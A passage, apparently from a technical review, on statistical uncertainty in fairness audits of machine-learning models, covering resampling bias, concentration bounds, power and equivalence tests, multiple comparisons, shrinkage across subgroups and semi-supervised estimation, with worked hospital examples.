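The debiased calibration error has the same problem. In the hospital example, the minority group's average squared error was 0.0006 before debiasing and −0.0013 after. If an auditor resamples the patients within each bin and debiases every resample, the results average about 0.0006 again. Debiasing a resample removes the noise that resampling added, but not the chance gaps in the original test set, which are present in every resample.

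Petersen and colleagues resample their debiased measure in this way and take the median, which brings back much of the bias they designed the measure to avoid. In one case study, they examined a model of depression risk built from national registry data on more than 400,000 people. They found that the model was clearly better calibrated for some groups than for others, and that the groups with worse calibration tended to be small. The difference may be real, but this method would produce the same pattern even if the model were equally well calibrated for everyone.

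A simple way around this is to use the resamples only for the spread and keep the original debiased estimate as the centre. Kumar and colleagues did this to calculate upper limits for calibration error from the variance of 100 resamples. The spread is still somewhat wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model, the standard deviation of the debiased squared error is about 1.7 times as large in resamples as in new test sets, so the interval will be too wide.

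*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses a formula instead of resampling to construct an interval around a debiased squared error. A separate rule determines whether the interval should include zero, because the estimate behaves differently when the model is perfectly calibrated. The interval's coverage approaches 95% as the test set grows, but this does not show how well the formula works for a group of 200.

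### What a fixed model and a fixed split leave out

All of these intervals describe one trained model. *Fairness Theatre* held every learned parameter fixed so that its intervals would exclude the effects of retraining. This is the right choice for a hospital that has bought a model and wants to know how well it works for a group of patients. It isn't enough for a researcher who claims that one training method produces fairer models than another, because a different random split of the data would have produced a different model and a different test set.

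Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Matters*, measured how much the data split affects results on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and, for each part, trains a model on the other nine and tests it on that part. They repeated this with 10,000 different random divisions and compared methods on accuracy and on the gap in true positive rates between age groups. They counted one method as better overall if it led by more than one percentage point on either measure and did not trail by more than that on the other.

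In 83% of the runs in one comparison, a method that builds fairness into training was better overall than one that adjusts decisions afterwards. In 11% it was more accurate but less fair, in 4% there was no practical difference, and in 2% it was worse overall. A researcher who ran cross-validation once, as is usual, would have had about a one-in-six chance of reaching a conclusion other than the most common one.

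They address this by using a single run to calculate a probability for each conclusion. They give each group's confusion matrix a probability distribution and combine the ten folds, adjusting for correlation between them because the ten models share most of their training data. If the correlation between folds is 0.1, they divide the pooled counts by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 1,000 tested applicants count as about 526. They estimate this correlation separately for each method and group, because some methods are more sensitive to the split than others.

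They tried this on the most misleading of the 10,000 divisions, where ordinary cross-validation led to a conclusion that very few of the other runs supported. Their method gave the most common conclusion a probability of 51% to 56%, and the misleading one 10% to 17%. When they assumed the same correlation for every method, as earlier work had done, the misleading conclusion was slightly more probable. However, all 10,000 runs used the same 1,000 applicants, so their benchmark doesn't account for chance variation in who was in the dataset.

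In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) use a nested bootstrap to include both sources of variation. They resample the whole dataset and split the result into a training set and a validation set. They then resample the training set many times, fit a new model each time, and measure its unfairness on the validation set. Their simulations used 100 outer resamples with at least 20 inner ones each, which would mean training at least 2,000 models for a single audit.

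They applied the method to 5,855 COMPAS defendants, using models with a built-in limit on how much of the prediction may depend on race, sex and age. Across the resamples, measured unfairness centred close to the limit, and some models exceeded it. A model that meets a fairness limit on the data used to build it may therefore exceed that limit on new data. Because they resample before splitting, copies of the same person can end up in both the training and the validation set. This could make a flexible model that memorises its training data look better than it is. Splitting the data by person before resampling would prevent this.

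### Bernstein bounds

Concentration inequalities offer an alternative to the bootstrap. They limit how far an average is likely to be from its true value, and they hold at any sample size as long as each case's contribution is bounded. Their intervals don't shrink to a single point when every case is correct. For five correct out of five, Hoeffding's inequality, the best known of these, gives an interval from 39% to 100%. That is wider than Clopper-Pearson's 48% to 100%, but Hoeffding's inequality also works for averages that aren't simple counts, such as the Brier score.

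Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, applies Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, to the gap in error rates between two groups. If n is the total number of cases and γ the smaller group's share of them, the probability that the estimated gap is off by more than t is at most

2 exp[−nt² / (2σ² + 2t/(3γ))]

Each case contributes its error (0 or 1) divided by its group's share, with a minus sign for one of the groups. σ² is the variance of these contributions. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for t gives half the width of a 95% interval. In the hospital example, the model's decision is wrong for 16.5% of the minority group and 16% of the majority group. With σ² estimated from the data, the interval for the gap is plus or minus 8.5 points, while the textbook formula gives plus or minus 5.2 points.

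Ethayarajh checked the method on a language dataset with ten genres of text, treating each genre as a group and the annotators' rate of disagreement as the error. Even with samples of 100, the 95% intervals contained the true gap every time. They were wider than necessary, since a 95% interval can miss 5% of the time.

The paper's best-known result concerns WinoBias, a dataset of 3,160 sentences that tests whether a language system relies on gender stereotypes when it works out whom a pronoun refers to. Suppose a system is 5 points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on the others. Ethayarajh calculated that it would take 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as WinoBias has, to conclude with 95% confidence that the system is biased, and that WinoBias is large enough to confirm only gaps of 9.75 points or more. Ethayarajh concludes that such datasets are too small to identify any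 but the most egregious biases.

Much of that requirement comes from the method, which sets σ² to its largest conceivable value. That value would apply only if the system got every sentence wrong. With two equal groups of independent sentences, an ordinary 95% interval around an observed gap of 5 points needs at most about 1,540 sentences in total to exclude zero, fewer than half the number in WinoBias.

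## When a group is too small to show either fairness or unfairness

A confidence interval shows which gaps between groups are consistent with the data, but someone still has to decide whether the model is fair enough to use. Many auditors base that decision on a hypothesis test, which often misses even a large disparity when the group is small.

### False alarms, missed differences and power

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, for example that a model has the same true positive rate in both groups. The auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a significance level chosen in advance, usually 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and calls the gap statistically significant.

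A false alarm is a significant gap where no real one exists, and the significance level limits how often this happens. A missed difference is a real gap that doesn't reach significance. Power is the probability that the test detects a real gap of a given size. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, a test at the 5% level has 80% power when each group has about this many positive cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

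The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. For true positive rates of 80% and 85%, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 positive cases per group. At a base rate of 10%, the auditor would have to test about 9,000 people in each group. Detecting a gap twice as large, 80% against 90%, takes only about 200 positive cases per group. Adding majority cases helps only up to a point, because a minority group with the 80% rate needs about 500 positive cases to detect the five-point gap even when the majority group is unlimited.

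The hospital's minority group has 20 positive cases. If the model really finds 70% of returning patients in that group and 75% in the majority group, the test has about an 8% chance of giving a significant result (its power), barely more than the 5% chance if there were no gap. Only an observed gap of about 20 points or more would be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true gap at least fourfold. About one in ten significant results would show a gap in the wrong direction. The test would have 80% power only if the true gap were at least about 31 points.

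### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of fairness

With 8% power, 92% of audits would find no significant difference even though the model misses more minority patients. Even if the model found only 55% of them, a gap of 20 points, the test would fail to detect the gap more than half the time. An auditor who treats a nonsignificant result as evidence of fairness would approve nearly any model if the test group were small enough.

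An equivalence test can provide evidence that a gap is small. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin in either direction. The auditor runs a one-sided test for each direction and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if both tests are significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

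Showing that two groups' rates differ by less than a set margin takes more data than detecting a gap of that size. If the true positive rate is 80% in both groups and the margin is 5 points, an equivalence test needs about 1,100 positive cases per group for 80% power. In the hospital example, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 27 points worse for the minority group to 11 points better. The interval includes zero, so the audit hasn't shown a disparity. It also extends well beyond 5 points on both sides, so the audit hasn't shown equivalence.

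In very large groups, a gap can be both statistically significant and acceptable. If its confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5 points, the gap is almost certainly real but well within a 5-point margin.

### Why overlapping intervals do not prove equality

Two groups can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though auditors often plot one interval per group and take overlap to mean that the groups do not differ. Suppose two groups have 1,000 positive cases each, and the model finds 80% of them in one group and 84% in the other. The 95% intervals are 77.5% to 82.5% and 81.7% to 86.3%, which overlap. But the 95% interval for the gap itself runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points, and the difference is significant (p = 0.02).

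The overlap rule misses some significant differences because it adds the two groups' margins of error. The margin of error for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is always smaller. If both groups have standard error s, their 95% intervals separate only when the estimates differ by more than 3.92s, but a difference of 2.77s is already significant. With 900 positive cases per group and true rates of 80% and 85%, the overlap rule would detect the gap about half the time, while a direct test of the difference would detect it 80% of the time.

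Intervals that don't overlap indicate a significant difference, at least when the groups are independent. The overlap rule causes few false alarms, but it misses more real gaps than a test of the difference does, especially when the groups are similar in size. In the hospital example, the majority group's standard error is so small that the rule is only about 12% stricter than the test. The simplest remedy is to plot an interval for the gap as well as one for each group.

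### A tolerance band in practice

In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) applied this reasoning to their own company's product. In prior authorization, a US health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. Anterior's system recommends either approving a request or escalating it to a human reviewer. The researchers audited 7,166 cases that nurses had also reviewed, and counted any disagreement with the nurse as an error.

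They set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance. If the 95% interval for a gap in error rates lay inside the margin, they called the difference negligible. If it lay entirely outside, they called the difference meaningful, and anything else was inconclusive. They also required 80% power to detect a 5-point gap before concluding that no meaningful disparity existed. The unadjusted results were as follows, with each gap equal to the first group's error rate minus the second's:

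| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points | 1.00 |
| Ages 22 to 50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points | 1.00 |
| Low and high socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 points | 0.88 |
| Non-white and white patients | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 points | 0.51 |

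Selvaraj and colleagues call the result for race inconclusive because of its low power, although the interval falls just inside the margin and would count as equivalence under their first rule. An interval already reflects sample size, so a separate power requirement adds little. But they had another reason for caution, because some treatment guidelines are harder to apply than others. When they adjusted for the guideline and one other characteristic, all three intervals for race extended beyond 5 points on at least one side.

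The 5-point margin is also generous for a system with an error rate of about 6%, because it would allow one group's error rate to be nearly twice another's. The sex and age results would be the same with a 2-point margin, since their intervals would still fit inside it. For race, a narrower margin would have made the unadjusted result inconclusive too. Only 13% of the cases had a documented race, so even a precise result might not apply to the rest.

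### Size-adaptive testing

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (SAFT) replaces fixed limits on a gap, such as the four-fifths rule from US employment law, with a test that depends on group size. The test compares a group's selection rate with that of everyone else. The auditor counts how many people were selected and how many were refused, both inside and outside the group.

If every cell has at least 30 people, SAFT uses a Wald test. The auditor divides the gap by its standard error, using the standard error formula for a difference between two proportions. The gap is significant at the 5% level if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

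If any cell has fewer than 30 people, SAFT uses a Bayesian model:

1. Start with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to every possible way of dividing the population among the four cells. The default version treats all divisions as equally likely.
2. Add the observed counts. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, concentrated around divisions that fit the data. The default starting point has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each cell.
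3. Draw many random divisions from this distribution and calculate the gap in selection rates for each.
4. Take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these gaps. If it excludes zero, report a disparity.

An extreme case shows why the Wald test needs a substitute. One test set from the Adult income data had a group of only two girls under 18, and the model predicted a low income for both. The Wald interval for the gap was −20.4 to −19.2 points, far too narrow for two people, because the group's estimated variance was zero. The Bayesian interval was −19 to 49 points.

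The researchers tested the cut-off of 30 by varying it and counting the disparities that SAFT found on the Adult data over 20 random splits. SAFT found 1,159 with a cut-off of 1, and between 1,096 and 1,098 with any cut-off from 10 to 1,000. The Wald test therefore seems to cause extra detections mainly when a cell has fewer than ten people.

#### The smallest group that can show a disparity

Auditors can also use SAFT to calculate when a group is too small to reveal a disadvantage. Suppose a model refuses 90% of all applicants, and the population outside the group is large. If the model refuses all n members of the group, the Bayesian model gives a probability of 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ that the group's true selection rate is still above 10%. To show that the model disadvantages the group, this probability must fall below 2.5%, which first happens at n = 35. In a smaller group, even refusing every member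 would not be enough. Ferrara calls this range of sizes a "no-power zone".

The number of refusals needed to show a disparity depends on how common refusals are overall. In a group of ten, six are enough if the model refuses 30% of everyone, but nine are needed if it refuses half.

Whether a group is too small also depends on the direction of the unfairness. When the model refuses 90% of people overall, a group of ten can never count as disadvantaged, but it counts as favoured if the model selects three or more of its members. That would happen by chance 7% of the time in a group with the same 10% selection rate as everyone else. The paper describes its Bayesian intervals as calibrated at any sample size, but here the false-alarm rate is 7% instead of the nominal 5%, and every false alarm wrongly marks the group as favoured.

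This happens because the default starting point pulls a small group's estimated selection rate towards 50%. The model selected neither of the two girls in the Adult data, yet their average estimated rate is 25%, higher than the roughly 20% for everyone else. The researchers acknowledge that the starting point is a modelling choice. They also tried starting points based on the training data, which gave narrower intervals for very small groups.

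On 20 random splits of the COMPAS data, a fixed limit of 10 points indicated a disparity for one small group in about half the splits, while SAFT produced the same result every time. This consistency doesn't necessarily make SAFT more accurate, because a test with almost no power will also produce the same result nearly every time. In a large group from the Adult data, SAFT found a significant gap smaller than 10 points. Its null hypothesis is a gap of exactly zero, so with enough data it will detect gaps too small to matter. SAFT has no equivalence test, so a group that is too small to judge gets the same result, "no statistically significant violation", as a large group with nearly equal selection rates.

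### How often real gaps go undetected

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* used simulated data with a known gap to measure how detection depends on group size. In the simulation, a model found 85% of positive cases in a large reference group and 70% in several smaller groups, a true gap of 15 points. The paper's significant-excess metric counts a gap only if the confidence interval excludes zero. The researchers recorded how often the test statistic for the gap exceeded 1.96, the threshold for certifying it.

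| Positive cases in the small group | Share of runs that certified the gap | Power from the standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 11% |
| 30 | 52% | 43% |
| 120 | 95% | 95% |

The simulation agrees fairly well with the formula, given the limited number of runs behind each figure. With five positive cases, the significant excess would usually be zero whether the model treated the group equally or missed its positive cases at twice the reference group's rate. The paper therefore recommends publishing the raw gaps, intervals, group sizes and a power analysis along with the metric, and treating a group without a certified gap as unresolved.

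Real clinical data can be just as limited. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compares two models that predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. It compares the models, a random forest and a logistic regression, within each of 158 groups chosen in advance. The test set had about 50,650 patients, and statistical power could be calculated for 156 of the groups. Power was adequate for 75% of groups defined by one attribute, 31% of two-way intersections and none of the three-way intersections.

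These percentages concern differences in AUROC between two models for the same patients, so they don't directly show how many groups would have enough data for a comparison with another group. But adding attributes reduces the number of deaths and survivors in each group, which makes any estimate of AUROC less precise. Even the 2,168 men with a cardiac diagnosis were too few by the study's criterion, as were the 581 cardiac patients aged 80 or over, the group with the highest score on Adu Bonsu's index of vulnerability.

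Besides having low power, tests on very small groups can raise false alarms. In simulations with 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the detection procedure still reported a difference 61% of the time. Its approximations became reasonably accurate at about 200 patients. A significant result in a very small group may therefore be an artifact of the method, so auditors should check the false-alarm rate at the group sizes they have.

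### Testing many groups

The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single test. If a model treats 20 groups equally well and the auditor runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 158 groups, the auditor should expect about eight false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 15 groups, each p-value must be below 0.33% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The correction also lowers power, so detecting a difference between 80% and 85% with 80% power takes about 1,640 positive cases per group instead of 900. For the 2,592 intersectional groups that Himmelreich and colleagues describe, it would take about 3,000 per group.

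The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a less strict correction that limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 5% × k/m, and reports the first k gaps. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* used this procedure on models trained without a fairness constraint. It certified gaps in true positive rates for an average of 27 of 35 overlapping groups on COMPAS, but for an average of only 0.3 of about 31 groups on German Credit. This difference doesn't show that the credit models were fairer, because their test sets had only 500 people, about a fifth as many as the COMPAS test sets.

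Adu Bonsu used the Romano-Wolf procedure, which resamples patients to measure how closely the tests are related. When groups overlap, their false alarms tend to occur together, and accounting for this makes the correction less severe than Bonferroni. No group met the study's full criteria for high priority, with or without the correction.

This problem is harder when an auditor searches the data for badly served groups. A search through thousands of possible groups will always find some with poor results, and testing those groups on the same data would make chance patterns look significant. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by searching and testing on separate data. They studied a model that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. A clustering algorithm used image features and the model's predictions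 to sort 22,263 validation images into 15 groups. They then assigned 22,281 test images to those groups, compared each group with all the other images and applied a Bonferroni correction.

After the correction, the true positive rate differed significantly in 7 of the 15 discovered groups and accuracy in 11. Of 17 groups based on recorded information such as sex, age and type of image, the true positive rate differed significantly in 6 and accuracy in 8. The true positive rate ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups, but only from 39% to 60% across the recorded ones.

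Part of that wider range comes from how Bissoto and colleagues formed the groups. The algorithm used the model's predictions, so it put many images with high scores together. In one such group, the model found 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients. Grouping images this way almost guarantees an unusual true positive rate at a fixed threshold. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, differed significantly in only one group.

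Separate test data and a correction protect against false alarms, but they can't make an estimate precise when a group has too few cases. For one discovered group, the estimated true positive rate was 39%, with a margin of error of 18 points, compared with 47% for the whole test set. The model may therefore serve that group much worse than average or somewhat better.

### The dispute over the burden of proof

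Petersen and colleagues prefer to show an interval for each group and leave the judgement to experts. An expert can consider how harmful it would be to miss a patient and how plausible a disparity is, neither of which a p-value reflects. But two experts may judge the same intervals differently, and one with a stake in the model can find a reason to accept it.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* argues for a formal test because a fixed limit is arbitrary and ignores group size. A test does apply the same rule to everyone, but the paper also defines a violation as a rejected null hypothesis. Under that definition, a model that refuses 90% of all applicants can't violate fairness for a group of 34, however it treats them. The paper does warn against using its intervals as the only justification for deployment.

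The main objection to demanding significance is that it gives the least protection to the smallest groups. This matters in practice when developers build the requirement into training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a training method that largely ignores gaps without enough statistical support, so that developers don't sacrifice accuracy to correct noise. The paper acknowledges that the method also withholds correction from a small group whose gap is real but uncertified. A less strict significance level would protect more small groups, but the method would also react to more noise.

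Himmelreich and colleagues treat the choice of null hypothesis as a moral question about who bears the burden of proof. They start from "minimal justice", their term for the requirement that the standard of fairness should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. Their own test of whether the model is good enough for every group can assign that burden in two ways.

The "optimist" presumes that the model meets a standard c in every group, and fails it only if some group's upper confidence limit is below c. The "pessimist" presumes that the model falls short in at least one group, and approves it only if every group's lower confidence limit is above c. Each rule also gives a score, which is the highest standard the model would pass.

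The two scores can be far apart. In the earlier example of ten groups of 50, the pessimist's score is the lower limit, 59%, and the optimist's is 81%. If we add a group of five in which the model is right about three people, that group's interval runs from 24% to 96%. The pessimist's score therefore drops to 24%, while the optimist's stays at 81%.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that both rules satisfy minimal justice because c is the same for every group. They concede that under the optimist's rule, a small group's actual performance may be far below the level for which the model passes. The standard is then formally equal, but only a large group can enforce it.

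The optimist's rule can also discourage testing, since a developer who suspects that a model performs poorly for some group does better by not testing more of its members. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by taking increasingly large samples from benchmark datasets, and found that both scores tended to rise. But the larger samples also gave the models more training data, so the scores may have risen because the models improved. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer enlarged only the test set.

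The pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect data, but very small groups can't pass it. Even if every prediction for a group is correct, an auditor using an exact one-sided 95% limit needs at least 29 test-set members from that group to conclude that the model is more than 90% accurate for them. A hospital that required this for every intersectional group would probably never approve a model, including one that would help the people in those groups.

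Only the optimist's rule needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because with enough groups some upper limit will fall below c by chance. The pessimist's rule passes a model only if every group passes, so extra groups make a mistaken approval less likely. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate both scores with the textbook standard error, which is zero for a group of one. A wrong prediction about that one person would reduce both scores to zero, so an auditor should use Wilson or exact limits instead.

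*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* partly answers the objection that small groups go unprotected. If someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, the auditor should examine how the decisions are made. According to the paper, this includes the design of the procedure, its input features, the ways the protected attribute could affect the outcome, and records of actual practice. For instance, the hospital's model is likely to underestimate minority patients' risk if it treats few previous visits as a sign of good health and those patients have had less access to care. An auditor can discover this without test cases from the group.

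Such evidence can justify changing the model, or not using it for the group, before enough outcomes are available. It can't show how many patients the model misses, and failing to find a suspicious mechanism doesn't mean there is none. The paper proposes using this kind of evidence but doesn't test how reliably auditors can find disparities with it.

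## Getting more precise estimates from few labelled cases

Testing more members of a small group makes estimates for that group more precise, but labels can be slow and expensive to obtain. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) reports that labelling one hospital discharge summary can take ten minutes and often involves several experienced clinicians. Other methods improve precision using existing labels. Each adds an assumption, for example that a group resembles related groups, and the estimate will be biased if the assumption is wrong.

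A slightly biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one if its variance is low enough, because an estimate's mean squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance. For example, an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 10 points has a root mean squared error of 10 points. An estimate with a bias of 4 points and a standard error of 5 has a root mean squared error of √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 points. However, the auditor can calculate the standard error but usually not the bias, because measuring the bias would take more labelled cases than the group has.

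### Borrowing from other groups

Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, moves each group's result towards the average of all groups, and moves it further when the result is less precise. Let Z be the group's observed result, σ its standard error, μ the average over groups and τ the standard deviation of the true results between groups. The pooled estimate is

μ + w(Z − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

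Suppose the hospital model's true positive rate averages 75% over many groups, and the true rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two groups with the same observed rate then get different estimates:

| Patients found | Observed rate | Standard error | w | Pooled estimate | Standard error after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 10.2 points | 0.19 | 74.0% | 4.5 points |
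| 140 of 200 | 70% | 3.2 points | 0.70 | 71.5% | 2.7 points |

In practice the auditor has to estimate μ and τ. The variance between groups, corrected by subtracting the sampling noise, is an estimate of τ².

An average over all groups ignores what particular groups have in common. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, let groups borrow from others that share an attribute. Their regression predicts each group's result from its race, age and sex, and from group averages such as the number of hospital visits in the previous year. It also has a separate term for every intersectional group, so it can match the observed results exactly if the data support that. They choose the coefficients θ that minimise

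Σ (predicted result − Z)²/σ² + λ Σ abs(θ)

The first sum, taken over groups, grows as predictions move further from the observed results, and it gives more weight to results that were measured more precisely. The second sum grows with the size of the coefficients. When λ = 0, the regression reproduces the observed results, and when λ is very large, it gives every group the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose the λ that gives the best predictions on held-out cases.

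One test of structured regression used a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true result for each of 32 groups, and drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions. A test set of this size had 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 members. Structured regression was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler forms of shrinkage did about as well, which suggests that most of the gain came from pooling rather than from the regression.

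The confidence intervals improved much less than the estimates. They contained the true value about as often as they should, but were at most about 20% narrower than ordinary intervals. An auditor could get the same reduction by labelling 56% more cases, so at best a group of 20 becomes as informative as a group of 31. Herlihy and colleagues also averaged coverage over all groups, which could hide an unusual group whose interval usually misses the true value.

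Pooling the standard errors also helped. Herlihy and colleagues assume that the variance of a group's result is a constant divided by the group's size, and they estimate that constant from all groups together. This way, a group of five in which the model makes no mistakes doesn't get a standard error of zero. In their tests, ordinary confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should when they used pooled standard errors, but not often enough when they used a separate standard error for each group.

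### How pooling can hide a harm

Pooling reduces the average error over all groups, but it can make the error much larger for a group that is unlike the others. Suppose the hospital model finds only half of the returning patients in one group, and finds 10 of the 20 in the test set. With the same 75% average and 5-point standard deviation, w is 0.17 and the pooled estimate is 71%, with an interval from 62% to 80%. The group's 25-point gap from the average now looks like a 4-point gap, and the interval excludes the true rate. The group's own Wilson interval, from 30% to 70%, includes the true rate and excludes 75%, so pooling has removed evidence of harm that the auditor already had. Publishing the unpooled result next to the pooled one would preserve that evidence.

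Structured regression has a similar weakness. A model might miss slightly more Black patients and slightly more women, but far more Black women than the sum of those two effects. Only a separate term for Black women can capture the extra harm. If the other coefficients stay fixed, the regression sets this term to zero unless the group's result differs from what the other terms predict by more than λσ²/2. Since σ² is inversely proportional to group size, a threshold of 3 points in a group of 100 becomes 30 points in a group of 10. In the smaller group, the estimate would usually include only the two milder effects.

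A statistical test can check whether a combination needs its own term, but it has little power when groups are small. Herlihy and colleagues ran such tests on 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers, transcribed by speech recognition systems from five companies. The systems generally made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women, and the regression estimates for both groups were closer to the average. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, they found a significant combined effect of race and sex (p < 0.001). When they first averaged the results for each speaker, race and sex each still mattered, but the combined effect was no longer significant. The analysis by speaker is more trustworthy because one person's recordings aren't independent, but 105 speakers may be too few to reveal a combined effect.

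### Filling in missing outcomes

Many auditors have scores for far more people than they have outcomes for. Suppose the hospital has scored another 2,000 minority patients whose 30 days aren't over yet. The model flags 400 of them, with an average score of 36%, and doesn't flag the other 1,600, whose average score is 3.5%. If the scores are calibrated for this group, about 144 flagged and 56 unflagged patients will return, which gives a true positive rate of 144/200, or 72%. But the auditor also has to check calibration. If the unflagged patients' average risk is actually 7%, about 112 of them will return, and the true positive rate is 144/256, or 56%.

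Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, therefore use the labelled cases to correct the scores first:

1. For each group, fit a curve with three parameters that converts scores into calibrated probabilities. The method assumes that the groups' parameters come from a common distribution, so a group with few labels borrows from the others.
2. Draw 800 sets of parameters that are plausible given the labelled cases.
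3. For each set, predict the missing outcomes, combine them with the known ones and calculate the gap between the groups.
4. Use the average of the 800 gaps as the estimate and their spread as its uncertainty.

The method was tested on public datasets by hiding most of the outcomes and comparing the estimated gap with the gap in the full test set. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap for a neural network when the method could use 200 labelled cases.

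| Groups compared on true positive rate | Labelled cases only | With unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income data, by sex | 16.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Bank marketing data, by age | 16.8 points | 4.8 points |
| COMPAS reoffending data, by sex | 10.0 points | 1.9 points |
| German Credit, by age | 4.7 points | 3.0 points |
| German Credit, by sex | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

The method helped much less on German Credit, whose full test set had only 334 people. Two hundred labelled cases already covered most of it, so few labels were left to predict.

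The method assumes that a curve with three parameters can describe how the scores are miscalibrated. If it can't, the predicted outcomes will be wrong on average, and extra unlabelled cases will not fix them. Ji and colleagues found that their intervals became too narrow as the number of labels grew. Gao and Gronsbell simulated a case with 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled people, in which the accuracy of the scores depended on the group and one other characteristic. The method substantially understated the gap in true positive rates, and only about 70% of its 95% intervals contained the true gap. With 1,000 labels, fewer than 40% did, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

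Gao and Gronsbell propose a safer version called Infairness. In each group, they fit a flexible regression that predicts the outcome from the score, other known facts such as age and type of insurance, and whether the model flagged the person. Including the flag makes the predicted number of positive cases in the labelled sample match the actual number almost exactly, among both flagged and unflagged people. True and false positive rates depend only on these counts, so the estimates approach the true values as more cases are labelled, even if the regression has the wrong shape.

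One audit used Infairness to test a model that detects depression from discharge summaries, with labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, the method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%, which makes the intervals about a quarter narrower. Neither approach found a significant gap. Infairness still needs a reasonable number of labels in each group. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, its intervals missed the true value too often, as did intervals from the labelled cases alone.

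### When the labelled cases are not a random sample

Both methods treat the labelled cases as a random sample of the people the model will serve. Labels from urban hospitals, for instance, may not represent rural patients. In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) simulated labelled samples that contained too many of some kinds of people and too few of others. In the most distorted samples, the average error in the measured gap between groups reached 25 to 40 points. Collecting more labels in the same way would not remove this error.

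Their correction requires a large unlabelled sample that does represent the population. It treats the positive cases as a mixture of clusters with similar features, and does the same for the negative cases. It assumes that groups and samples differ in how common each cluster is, but not in what the cases within a cluster look like. An algorithm estimates the clusters' shares, and the auditor reweights the labelled cases to match. If one cluster accounts for 30% of a group's positive cases but only 10% of the labelled positive cases, each labelled case in it counts three times.

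The correction removed most of the error in the simulations. However, the researchers generated the data from exactly this kind of mixture and gave the algorithm the number of clusters, so the simulations show how well it works when its main assumption is true.

They also applied it to MutPred2, a tool that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. The labelled variants came from ClinVar, a public database that often omits patients' ancestry for privacy, so an ordinary audit by ancestry was impossible. But the method can learn about each group from unlabelled data, here 851,704 variants from the general population. All the estimated gaps between Europeans and four other ancestry groups were below 2.1 points, though 15 of 36 were statistically significant. The largest gap in true positive rates was 1.1 points, between Europeans (56.6%) and people of African ancestry (55.5%).

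These small gaps are reassuring only if harmful variants in the same cluster are alike across groups. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues assume that, within a cluster, the tool detects harmful variants equally well for every group, so a gap can arise only because groups have different mixes of clusters. If harmful variants in the same cluster look different in people of African ancestry, the method will miss the resulting errors.

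### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

An auditor needs graded answers to check whether a chatbot answers different groups equally well. Many developers grade them with another language model, called an AI judge, because it can grade thousands of answers cheaply. But the judge makes mistakes, and it may grade some groups' conversations more leniently than others'.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure and subtract the judge's average error:

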